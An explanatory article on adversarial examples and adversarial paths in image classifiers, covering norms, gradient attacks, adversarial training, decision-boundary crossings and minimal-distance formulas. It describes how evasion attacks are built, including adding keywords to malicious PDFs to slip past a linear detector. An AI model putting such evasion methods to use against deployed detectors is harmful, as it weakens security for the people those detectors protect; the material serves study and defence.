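# Adversarial paths: minimal changes that carry an input from one label to another

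## Classifiers, gradients and distances between inputs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "panda" or "school bus". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Even when a network is highly accurate on ordinary photographs, someone with access to it can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network assigns it to a different class. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. An adversarial path is a continuous curve of inputs from the original picture to an adversarial example, along which the label changes while visible change stays within a stated limit. Describing such a path requires a space of inputs and a measure of length, and finding one requires a rule for choosing the direction.

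### Images as points

A digital colour picture is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three values, for the strength of red, green and blue. Classifiers commonly use pictures 224 pixels wide and 224 high, which have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The list is a vector, or a point in a 150,528-dimensional space called the input space. Almost every point in that space looks like television static, and photographs occupy a tiny part of it. Moving in a straight line from one photograph to another gradually fades the first into the second, and the midpoint looks like a double exposure.

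A classifier maps each input in this space to a list of scores, one per class, and the input's label is the class with the highest score. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture the scores 4 for panda, 2 for bear and 1 for cat. The margin is the score of the current class minus the highest score of any other class, so here it is 2. If someone alters the picture until panda and bear both score 3, the margin falls to zero and the picture lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. Any further change in favour of bear, however small, changes the label to bear.

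Most networks convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The scores 4, 2 and 1 become about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. Softmax keeps the order of the classes, so it doesn't move the boundary. The probabilities are used to calculate the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is 0.17 for the picture above and 0.76 for the altered one with scores of 3, 3 and 1. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the average loss over the labelled examples.

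The network computes scores from a picture in stages. Each stage multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. The stages in the middle are hidden layers, the numbers they produce are activations, and the vector of activations that one layer produces for an input is the input's representation. A representation is also a point in a space, and directions in that space are meaningful. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the images that most strongly activated a single unit of a layer, and then for the images whose representations reached furthest in a random direction. Both searches returned groups of images that clearly resembled each other, such as handwritten digits with the same kind of stroke. They concluded that the space as a whole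 contains the information, rather than its individual units.

### The gradient with respect to the input

A network's output depends on its weights and its input. Training adjusts the weights while the examples stay fixed, whereas an attack changes the image while the weights stay fixed (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018, lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*). Both use gradients. The gradient with respect to the input has one entry per colour value, which gives the rate at which the loss, the margin or a single class score changes when that value alone rises slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradients for training, also computes this one in a single backward pass through the network.

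If g is the gradient at the picture x and δ is a small change to the picture, the new output is roughly the old one plus the dot product of g and δ, which is found by multiplying each slope by the change in its colour value and adding up the results. The dot product equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. For a step of a given length, the output therefore increases fastest when δ points along g and decreases fastest when δ points the opposite way. To a first approximation, a step at 60 degrees to the gradient changes the output half as much as a step of the same length along it, and a step at a right angle doesn't change it.

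*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) considers level sets, the sets of inputs to which a model gives the same confidence for a class. Confidence is constant along any smooth curve inside a level set, so its rate of change, which is the dot product of the gradient with the curve's direction, is zero. The gradient must therefore be perpendicular to the level set. At a typical 224 by 224 picture, there is one direction of fastest change and 150,527 independent directions perpendicular to it, in which the confidence stays level for a small step.

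The approximation holds only near the point where the gradient is computed. In a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point, and its value at one point doesn't indicate how it will change further away. In a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs, the gradient is the list of weights, so it is the same everywhere.

### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation is the difference between the changed input and the original. Researchers measure its size with one of four norms, applied here to the vector (3, 0, −4, 0).

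| Norm | Rule | Value |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | Count the entries that are not zero | 2 |
| l1 | Add up the sizes of the entries, ignoring signs | 7 |
| l2 | Square the entries, add them and take the square root | 5 |
| l-infinity | Take the size of the largest entry | 4 |

The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The l0 count is not strictly a norm, since doubling a vector doesn't change the count, but it is still called one. Researchers studying an attack usually fix a perturbation budget, written epsilon, which is the largest perturbation allowed in the chosen norm. None of the four measures captures what a person sees, but they are used as stand-ins for it and are all easy to compute.

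In a space with so many dimensions, different norms can give very different sizes for the same change. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 1. Shifting every value up or down by 3/255 gives an l-infinity size of 3/255, or about 0.012, and an l2 size of 3/255 times the square root of 150,528 (about 388), or 4.6. Turning just seven pixels from black to white also gives an l2 size of 4.6, but an l-infinity size of 1, the largest possible. The l2 size also depends on resolution. The same shift of 3/255 on a 32 by 32 picture has an l2 size of only 0.65, so an l2 budget is hard to interpret without knowing the resolution.

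The norm also determines which step raises the output most. Let (3, 0, −4, 0) now be a gradient. Under an l2 budget of 1, the best step follows the gradient and raises the output by 5. Under an l-infinity budget of 1, the best step raises the first value by 1 and lowers the third by 1, which raises the output by 7.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* how small changes to many values can add up to a large change in a linear score. Files with 8 bits per value discard any detail finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier has no reason to react to smaller changes. But if a linear score has n weights of average size m, moving every value by epsilon in the direction that its weight favours shifts the score by epsilon × m × n. This effect grows with the number of dimensions, while the l-infinity size of the perturbation stays the same.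 At 150,528 dimensions and 3/255 per value, the shift is about 1,771 times m. If the signs were chosen at random instead of from the gradient, the perturbation would have the same size in every norm, but most of the contributions would cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would then be about 4.6 times m, nearly 400 times smaller.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most of the experiments use two collections of labelled pictures. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each image has only 3,072 values, so experiments take little computation.

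ImageNet is far larger. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 14,197,122 photographs in the full collection, but in work on classifiers the name usually refers to the subset used for their annual competition. Since 2012 that subset has had 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Paid online workers voted on whether each candidate picture showed the intended class, and when the organisers checked 1,500 of the test images they found five wrong labels. A changed label on ImageNet can mean that a panda is classified as a bus, or that one breed of terrier is classified as another, which many people would also get wrong on the unaltered photograph.

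Much of the early work uses a third collection, MNIST, which consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Spammers were disguising their messages from filters long before anyone attacked image networks, and the first gradient attacks came out of computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper later posted online, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) considered a classifier that separates malicious from legitimate inputs by the sign of a score. Their attacker starts from a malicious sample and follows the score's gradient downhill, towards "legitimate", while staying within a maximum distance of the original sample.

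Biggio and colleagues illustrated the method on MNIST with a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s. They limited the total change to an l1 size of 5,000 grey levels, an average of about 6 out of 255 per pixel. The attack turned a "3" into an image that the classifier labelled "7", although it looked only slightly like a 7. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to such a file but cannot safely remove them, so they allowed only additions. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear detector.

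Neural networks did better in the same test, but this had little to do with security. Far from the boundary, their output was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the descent stopped almost immediately. When the attackers added a second term that pulled each sample towards regions with many legitimate files, the attack succeeded much more often. A failed gradient attack may therefore mean that the boundary is far away, or only that the gradient was too small to follow.

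Szegedy and his co-authors studied the problem in large image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label. They got AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, to label pictures of quite different things "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST, an adversarial distortion of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the attacked networks' accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the networks still labeled about half of them correctly.

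The perturbations also caused errors in networks other than the one they were made for. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Perturbations made for a network from one half, enlarged to a distortion of 0.1, produced an error rate of 43 per cent in a network from the other half, compared with 2.7 per cent for random noise of the same size. At their original size of about 0.06, they produced an error rate of only 5.9 per cent, so the transfer was far from complete.

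The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes a natural-looking input, made by a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real one, that causes the model to give a wrong output.

### Adversarial training

The best-known remedy is adversarial training. Each training step takes a batch of labelled images, searches within the budget for the perturbation of each image that most raises the loss under the current weights, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, which keep their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used a version that needs less computation because the search is a single gradient step. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25 per pixel, their network's error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size left the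 error at 86 to 90 per cent.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimum over a maximum. The aim is to find the weights that minimise the average, over the data, of the worst loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. Nobody can compute that worst loss exactly for a large network, so they approximated it with many small gradient steps. The quality of this search mattered, because with large budgets, networks trained against single-step attacks learned to resist those perturbations but had no defence against multi-step ones. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 per colour value, the multi-step method produced a network that labelled 87.3 per cent of clean test images correctly and 45.8 per cent under the strongest attack they tried. Ordinary training of the same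 design reached 95.2 per cent on clean images, so the gain in resistance reduced ordinary accuracy. Later models have improved on these figures.

Adversarial training also changes the hidden layers. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, fitted a linear formula that used an image network's activations for a photograph to predict how regions of the human brain respond to it. They then perturbed the photographs within an l2 budget of 5. The predictions changed much less when they were based on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, than when they were based on standard networks, where they changed greatly. Before the perturbation, both kinds of network had matched the brain data about equally well. The formula was linear in every case, so the greater stability most likely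 comes from the networks' representations.

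## What an adversarial path is

An adversarial path is a continuous function g that gives an input g(t) for each number t from 0 to 1. The model assigns one label to the original input g(0) and a different label to g(1), and the visible difference between g(t) and g(0) stays within a stated limit at every t. The limit is usually a perturbation budget, which means the size of g(t) − g(0) in the chosen norm is at most epsilon.

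The same definition works for representations, with g(t) standing for a vector of activations. Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, looked for continuous paths in both input space and representation space. The layers of a network are continuous functions, so every path of inputs produces a path of representations, but a path of representations may not come from any path of inputs. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that a network's output space can contain regions that no input reaches. A curve drawn directly through a hidden layer may also pass through points that correspond to no picture.

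Researchers have not settled on one definition or name for an adversarial path. *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017) describes a "deformation trajectory", which runs from a clean image, through the point where two classes tie, to an image with the network's second choice of label. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, plot "attack trajectories", which are straight lines in the direction given by an attack. Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, treat an attack as a curve that raises the loss as fast as possible with a speed of at most 1. Horenko (2023), in *Entropic perspective on AI resilience, data-minimal learning and optimal control*, defines a minimal adversarial perturbation that connects two points but does not specify the route between them. The "effective path" of Qiu, Leng and colleagues, in *Adversarial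 Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, is a set of neurons and connections inside the network that together lead to its output for an image, rather than a path between inputs.

### Four cases

A path can change the model's label, a person's label, both or neither.

| | Person's label stays the same | Person's label changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's label changes** | Adversarial path | Ordinary morph |
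| **Model's label stays the same** | No change | Label-preserving path |

In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) altered a photograph of a revolver until GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled it "golf ball", although a person would still see a revolver. The straight line from the original photograph to the altered one is an adversarial path.

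Balasubramanian and colleagues produced the opposite mismatch with a label-preserving path. By moving along a level set, they turned a picture of a goose into what any person would call a Scottish terrier, while a standard ResNet-50 labelled every picture on the way "goose" with very high confidence. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) similarly moves a handwritten 6 towards an 8 while the network's output stays at 6. It calls the result an adversarial example, so even that term doesn't reliably indicate which label changed.

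In an ordinary morph, the model's label and a person's label both change, as they would if a photograph of a panda slowly faded into one of a bus. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, produced morphs with an attack. They followed the gradient of an adversarially trained model, with a budget much larger than the one used in training, and the resulting images often looked like members of another class. Moving in a straight line from the original to such an image gave a smooth and plausible transition. With a standard network, the same procedure and budget gave only a noisy version of the original. The kind of path therefore depends on the model as well as the algorithm.

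Random noise usually doesn't change the classifier's label. Sutton (2024), in *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?*, added 2,000 random perturbations to a picture of a plane, and only 4 (0.2 per cent) changed the label. With larger perturbations to a picture of a cat, 83 of 2,000 did. These counts cover only the endpoints, so a line to one of them could in principle leave the class and return. Yu and colleagues found the same contrast in their plots, where the boundary was far away in a random direction but sometimes within a single grey level per pixel in an adversarial one. According to *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023), this makes added noise an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples.

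The table sorts paths by labels, but the definition is stricter because it limits visible change. A plane under heavy noise is still a plane, but the noise is visible. If the model relabels it "cat", the path belongs in the adversarial cell of the table, even though it may exceed the definition's limit on visible change.

### Distance, length and step size

Three quantities can describe how large a path is. The distance between its endpoints is the size of g(1) − g(0). Its length is the distance travelled along the curve, which for a path made of straight pieces is the sum of their lengths. Its largest step is the biggest difference between neighbouring pictures in the sequence used to compute or display the path.

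Suppose a picture has just two pixels, with values (0.2, 0.2), and the model changes its label at (0.5, 0.2). One path jumps straight there. Another raises the second pixel to 0.6, then raises the first to 0.5, then lowers the second back to 0.2, always in steps of 0.01. In the l2 norm, the sizes are:

| Path | Endpoint distance | Length | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single jump | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
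| Detour in 110 steps | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.01 |

The two paths have the same endpoint distance. The detour is almost four times as long, but its largest step is one-thirtieth the size. The detour's far corner, (0.5, 0.6), is 0.5 away from the start. With a budget of 0.4, the final picture would be within the budget but some of the pictures on the way would not, so the definition applies the budget at every t.

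Weigand and colleagues use separate symbols for step size (τ) and budget (ε). In a two-dimensional demonstration, they fixed the budget at 0.2 and reduced the step size from 0.2 to 0.001. A single step of 0.2 can use up the whole budget, while steps of 0.001 need at least 200. Step size also affects how well an attack estimates the distance to the boundary. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, point out that a one-step attack uses its full budget even when the boundary is much closer, whereas an attack that takes small steps can stop as soon as the label changes. Limiting only the step size doesn't keep the total change small, since many unnoticeable steps can add up to an obvious change.

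An adversarial path can grow longer while its ends stay close in l0 distance, the number of input values that differ between them. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* describes a chain of changes that always alters the same few input values, so however long it gets, its ends differ in at most about as many values as the network has outputs.

All three quantities depend on how one measures the difference between two pictures. *IMPUS* (2023), a method for morphing one image into another, uses LPIPS, a perceptual distance designed to agree with human judgements of similarity. Equal steps in t can produce unequal steps in LPIPS, so the method searches for values of t that keep the LPIPS distance between neighbouring pictures constant.

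### Every path between labels meets the boundary

Let A be the starting label, and let M(x) be A's score minus the highest score among the other classes. A stays fixed along the whole path, so M becomes negative once another class scores higher. Each score is a continuous function of the input, because the network only multiplies, adds and applies continuous functions. The maximum of several continuous functions is also continuous, so M is continuous, and M(g(t)) changes continuously with t. Since M(g(t)) is positive at t = 0 and negative at t = 1, it must be zero somewhere in between, by the intermediate value theorem. At that point, A ties with the highest-scoring other class, and the picture lies on the decision boundary.

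*Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses this argument for straight lines between training images of two classes, but it holds for curves of any shape. The rival label at the crossing may differ from the final label. For example, a path from "panda" to "bus" may pass through "bear" first. The argument does require the classifier to be continuous. Horenko's classifier divides the input space into cells and gives constant probabilities inside each one, so its margin can jump from positive to negative at a cell wall without being zero.

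Bisection finds a point on a path where the label changes. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. For example, suppose a classifier for two-pixel pictures with values u and v gives class A the score 1 − u and class B the score v². Along the straight path g(t) = (t, t), the margin of A over B is 1 − t − t², which falls from 1 at the start to −1 at the end, so the label changes from A to B along the way.

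| t tested | Margin of A | Label | Crossing lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | −0.3125 | B | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | −0.0156 | B | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | 0.1211 | A | 0.5625 and 0.625 |
| 0.59375 | 0.0537 | A | 0.59375 and 0.625 |

The exact crossing is at (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Each bisection test halves the interval, regardless of the number of pixels, and needs only the labels, not the scores. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) limits the search to ten tests, which narrow the crossing to about a thousandth of the segment. *Persistent Classification* (2024) continues a similar search until the point is within machine precision of the boundary. *ABLE* (2025) brackets the boundary without bisection. It attacks an input until the label changes, then attacks the result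 until the original label returns, which leaves one point on each side.

Bisection finds a crossing, but not necessarily the first. Suppose the label along a line is "panda" up to t = 0.2, "bus" from 0.2 to 0.3, "panda" again up to 0.8 and "bus" from there on. The test at 0.5 returns "panda", so the search moves to the second half and ends at 0.8, four times as far from the start as the nearest crossing. *Multi-attacks* (2023) shows how to construct such lines by choosing a perturbation P so that the original plus P, plus 2P, plus 3P and so on each receive a label chosen in advance, though the perturbation in its example is large. *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* instead tests the line from one end to the other in small steps. This takes more tests, but it misses the first crossing only if the label changes and changes back between two consecutive tests.

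### When the route matters

In the most common setting, where perturbations must stay within a norm budget, an adversarial path exists exactly when an adversarial example does. If a perturbation δ is within the budget, so is every point on the straight path x + tδ, for t from 0 to 1, because tδ is never larger than δ. Pixel values also stay within their range, since each one moves between two permitted values. In the l2 norm, the straight path is also the shortest.

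A norm ball is convex, so it contains the segment between any two of its points. The straight path requires only that the set contain the segment from the original picture to every other permitted picture, which is a weaker property. Balasubramanian and colleagues call a set star-like if it contains a point that can be joined to every other point by a segment inside the set. An l0 budget of seven pixels gives a set that is star-like but not convex. Shrinking a seven-pixel perturbation leaves at most seven pixels changed, but the midpoint between two such perturbations can differ from the original in fourteen.

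Under some limits, the straight line between two permitted inputs leaves the permitted set. Tsipras and colleagues mention rotations and translations as alternatives to norm budgets. The midpoint of the straight line between a photograph and a copy rotated by 30 degrees is a double exposure, not a rotated photograph. To stay within the permitted set, the path has to rotate the photograph gradually, which makes it curved in pixel space. The route also matters when every intermediate picture has to look natural, so *IMPUS* judges a morph on how realistic its images are, as well as on how direct and smooth the sequence is.

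A path may also have to keep some property of the model's output. *MoCo-EA* (2026) tests whether mixtures of two perturbations that each fool an ImageNet classifier also fool it. When each perturbation had to fool the classifier on two images at once, success along the straight line between perturbations dropped substantially, and the method uses optimised curves instead. Regions with a single label are not convex. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), 11 per cent of the straight lines between "ship" images left the region with that label, although paths of several segments connected every pair within it.

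Sometimes researchers study the path itself. Vrabel and colleagues drew straight lines between pictures that GoogLeNet assigned to the same class and recorded the loss for that class along each line. Between two real photographs, the highest loss averaged 2.27, which corresponds to a probability of about 10 per cent for the class. Between a real photograph and an adversarial example, it averaged 5.82, or about 0.3 per cent. To go around these high-loss stretches, they took the point of highest loss and moved it only at right angles to the line until its loss was low. One such bend was usually enough to connect two real photographs by a low-loss path, but paths to adversarial examples needed more.

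They then trained a detector on these loss curves and the model's scores. On CIFAR-10, it was 93.7 per cent accurate against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for very small perturbations, while the best of five rival detectors reached 86.8 per cent. Against a simple one-step attack, it was 69.8 per cent accurate, while the best rival reached 99.6 per cent. The line therefore contains information that the label at its endpoint does not, but how useful that information is for detection depends on the attack.

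Swaminathan and Akgün asked whether different routes between the same two pictures are interchangeable. Two routes with the same ends form a loop. If a surface of inputs with the same label fills the loop, one route can be continuously deformed into the other without changing the label. They tested 1,000 loops on each of six ImageNet classifiers and found such a surface for all 6,000. They could check the labels only at sampled points, so they could have missed a small region with another label. This limitation applies to any experiment that reports a label along a whole curve.

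## The smallest change that alters a label

In the l2 norm, the shortest adversarial path is the straight line from the original image to the nearest image that the model labels differently. Its length is the minimal adversarial distance, which can also be measured in other norms. A short formula gives this distance for a linear classifier. For a deep network, an exact calculation can take too long to be practical, so researchers usually compute upper or lower bounds instead.

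### Three formulations

Let x be the original picture, y its correct label and δ the perturbation. Researchers define the search for δ in three ways, all of which require the altered picture x + δ to be a valid image.

| Formulation | Goal | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | Make the size of δ as small as possible | The label of x + δ is not y |
| Maximum loss | Make the loss at x + δ as large as possible | The size of δ is at most epsilon |
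| Weighted sum | Make the size of δ plus c times a penalty as small as possible | None |

Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-norm problem in their first paper on adversarial examples. Solving it gives a separate distance for each picture. The maximum-loss problem, the inner step of adversarial training, came later, as Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) note in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*. Its solution shows only whether the label can change within a given budget.

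The first two problems are closely related. If the minimal distance for a picture is 0.03, a perfect maximum-loss search fails at every budget below 0.03 and succeeds at every budget above it, so one could find the distance by trying different budgets. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) uses this idea in an attack that shrinks the budget after a success and enlarges it after a failure. Conversely, a single minimum-norm answer shows which budgets are large enough for an attack to succeed. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, count this as a clear advantage, because a maximum-loss attack has to start again for each budget.

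Whether a higher loss means a changed label depends on the choice of loss. Suppose a classifier gives one altered panda image probabilities of 40 per cent for panda, 30 for bear and 30 for cat, and gives another 45, 50 and 5. The first has a cross-entropy loss of 0.92 and the second only 0.80, but only the second has changed its label. Maximizing cross-entropy would therefore select the first. The negative of the margin avoids this problem because it is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest score.

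The weighted sum is a practical substitute for the minimum-norm problem. A label changes abruptly, so it provides no useful gradient for an optimization method. The penalty changes more smoothly, shrinking as the picture approaches the desired label. Szegedy and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss for the desired label as the penalty. They noted that the substitution would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), but is only approximate for neural networks. According to Liang and colleagues, penalty methods may even return a picture whose label has not changed.

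*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compared seven penalties and found a threefold difference in distortion between the best and the worst. One of the best takes the highest score among the other classes, subtracts the score of the desired class, and replaces negative results with zero. It uses the raw scores instead of the softmax probabilities because the raw scores change more steadily. Along the straight line from a picture to its adversarial example, the desired class's score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Softmax turns this rise into an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the start. The slope of one probability-based penalty averaged about a millionth at the original picture and a half at the nearest adversarial example. If the penalty's weight, c, was large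 enough to start the search, it was therefore far too large later on, and the search moved towards the new label without keeping the change small.

Even with a good penalty, the choice of c matters. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely changed the label when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always changed the label but produced larger perturbations. They recommend using the smallest c that succeeds. In 70 per cent of cases, this gave a distortion within 5 per cent of the best they found with any c, and in 98 per cent of cases it was within 30 per cent.

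### Targets and valid images

An untargeted problem accepts any wrong label for x + δ, while a targeted problem requires one chosen label t. The untargeted distance is the smallest of the targeted distances, so an exact answer on ImageNet could require solving 999 targeted problems for each picture. The distance can vary greatly with the target. In one of Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, the average l2 distance was 1.94 for the easiest wrong digit, 3.47 for a randomly chosen one and 6.03 for the hardest. Targets can also help in untargeted problems. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses them to steer some of its searches but accepts any misclassification that results.

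Most of these definitions start from the correct label, so a picture the model already misclassifies has a distance of zero. For a correctly classified picture, the distance is the same whether one starts from the correct label or the model's.

Every pixel value in a valid image is between 0 and 1. An attack can enforce this by clipping, which sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Carlini and Wagner also tried replacing each pixel value with (tanh(v) + 1)/2, where v can be any number. Since tanh(v) is always between −1 and 1, the pixel value stays between 0 and 1 without clipping.

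Image files also restrict each value to one of 256 levels. Carlini and Wagner ignored this restriction and then rounded the result. If rounding made the attack fail, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time, which worked in every case. Rounding matters most for very small perturbations. Some of theirs made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which moves a value by a single level.

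Outside photography, data can be within range and still be implausible. In *MiniFool*, Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025) attack classifiers of particle-physics measurements by minimising a weighted sum of two terms. For the first, they divide each change by the uncertainty of the measured value, then square and average the results. The second is the squared difference between the original class's probability and a target, usually zero. They don't keep raising the weight to force a label change. If only implausible changes would flip the label, the best solution keeps the original label, which they take as a sign of a robust classification. On MNIST, the attack changed the network's label to the correct one for about 80 per cent of the digits it had misclassified.

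### The formula for a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes has margin M = w·x + b at input x, where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and the dot is the dot product. A perturbation δ changes the margin by w·δ. To reach the boundary, δ must lower the margin by M.

In the l-infinity norm, a perturbation of size r can move every value by at most r. It lowers the margin by at most r times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the l1 norm of w. The smallest r that can reach the boundary is therefore M divided by that sum. The other norms work the same way, except that a different norm of w, called the dual norm, goes in the denominator:

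minimal distance = margin / dual norm of the weights

The dual of the lp norm is the lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so l2 is its own dual, and l1 and l-infinity are duals of each other. Hölder's inequality guarantees that no perturbation δ can do better than the limit set by the dual norm, and choosing δ to match the weights reaches that limit exactly.

For example, let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). The margin is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20.

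| Norm of δ | Dual norm of w | Distance | Smallest δ | Point on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 5 | 20/5 = 4 | (−2.4, −3.2) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| l-infinity | 7 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (−2.86, −2.86) | (0.14, 1.14) |
| l1 | 4 | 20/4 = 5 | (0, −5) | (3, −1) |

The three shortest paths end at different points of the same boundary. The l2 path meets the boundary at a right angle, and *DeepFool* (2015) uses this as the starting point for an attack on networks. The l-infinity path changes both values by the same amount, while the l1 path changes only the value with the largest weight.

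The formula ignores the limits on valid values. Suppose this example doesn't allow negative values. The l1 solution (3, −1) is then invalid, and clipping it to (3, 0) leaves a margin of 4, so the label doesn't change. The best valid solution lowers the second value by 4 and the first by 4/3, for a total of about 5.33 instead of 5. Croce and Hein's attack finds the nearest valid point on a linear boundary exactly, in about the time it takes to sort the pixel values. DeepFool, by their account, finds the nearest point and then clips it.

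The same example shows how c works in a weighted sum. If the size is the squared l2 distance and the penalty is the remaining margin, the sum for a step of length s towards the boundary is s² + c(20 − 5s) until the margin reaches zero. With c = 1, the sum is smallest at s = 2.5, which is short of the boundary. With any c of 1.6 or more, it is smallest at s = 4, the minimal distance.

With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own boundary with the current one. Croce and Hein divide each difference in score by the dual norm of the difference in weights and choose the smallest result. The class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score. If the score for panda is 2 above bear's and 3 above cat's, but the differences in weights have dual norms of 1 and 3, the boundary with bear is 2 away and the boundary with cat is 1 away. In a targeted problem, the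 target must outscore every other class, not just the current one, so the distance may be longer than this calculation gives.

The l-infinity distance to the boundary becomes tiny when the input has many dimensions. Suppose a linear classifier for 224 by 224 colour pictures has 150,528 weights of equal size, and its weight vector w has an l2 norm of 1. Each weight is then about 1/388 in size, and the l1 norm of w is about 388. A picture with a margin of 1 is at an l2 distance of 1 from the boundary, but its l-infinity distance is only about 1/388, or 0.66/255, so changing every colour value by about two-thirds of a level would reach the boundary. An image file can't store two-thirds of a level, but changing about two-thirds of the values by one full level has the same effect.

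With the same margin and the same kind of weights, the l-infinity distance would be 4.6/255 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 9.1/255 for an MNIST digit. The l2 distance would be 1 in every case. The l-infinity figures assume the weights are spread out. If a single pixel value had all the weight, it would have to change by 1, from black to white.

### Why deep networks have no such formula

Many networks use ReLU, a rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each ReLU is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs zero. If every ReLU keeps its setting, the network is linear, and the pictures that produce those settings form a convex region. Finding the nearest boundary point within one such region is easy, but there can be very many regions. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that checking n ReLUs case by case can mean solving 2ⁿ separate problems. Their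 test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had only 300 ReLUs each, which could still mean about 2 × 10⁹⁰ problems.

The problem as a whole is also not convex, so a search can end at a boundary point that is closer than those around it but not the closest overall. For example, an input with a single value might have a margin that falls steadily to the right, reaching zero 5 units away, but rises a little to the left before dropping to zero 1 unit away. A search that follows the gradient downhill would go right and end at a boundary point five times as far away as the nearest one.

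Katz and colleagues proved that no fast method can avoid this difficulty in every case, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. They studied the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network, given linear limits on its inputs and outputs, has a permitted input that gives a permitted output. The search for a targeted adversarial example within an l-infinity budget has this form, because the budget limits each pixel and the target's score must be at least as high as every other. They showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that a solution is quick to check, but a fast method of finding one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

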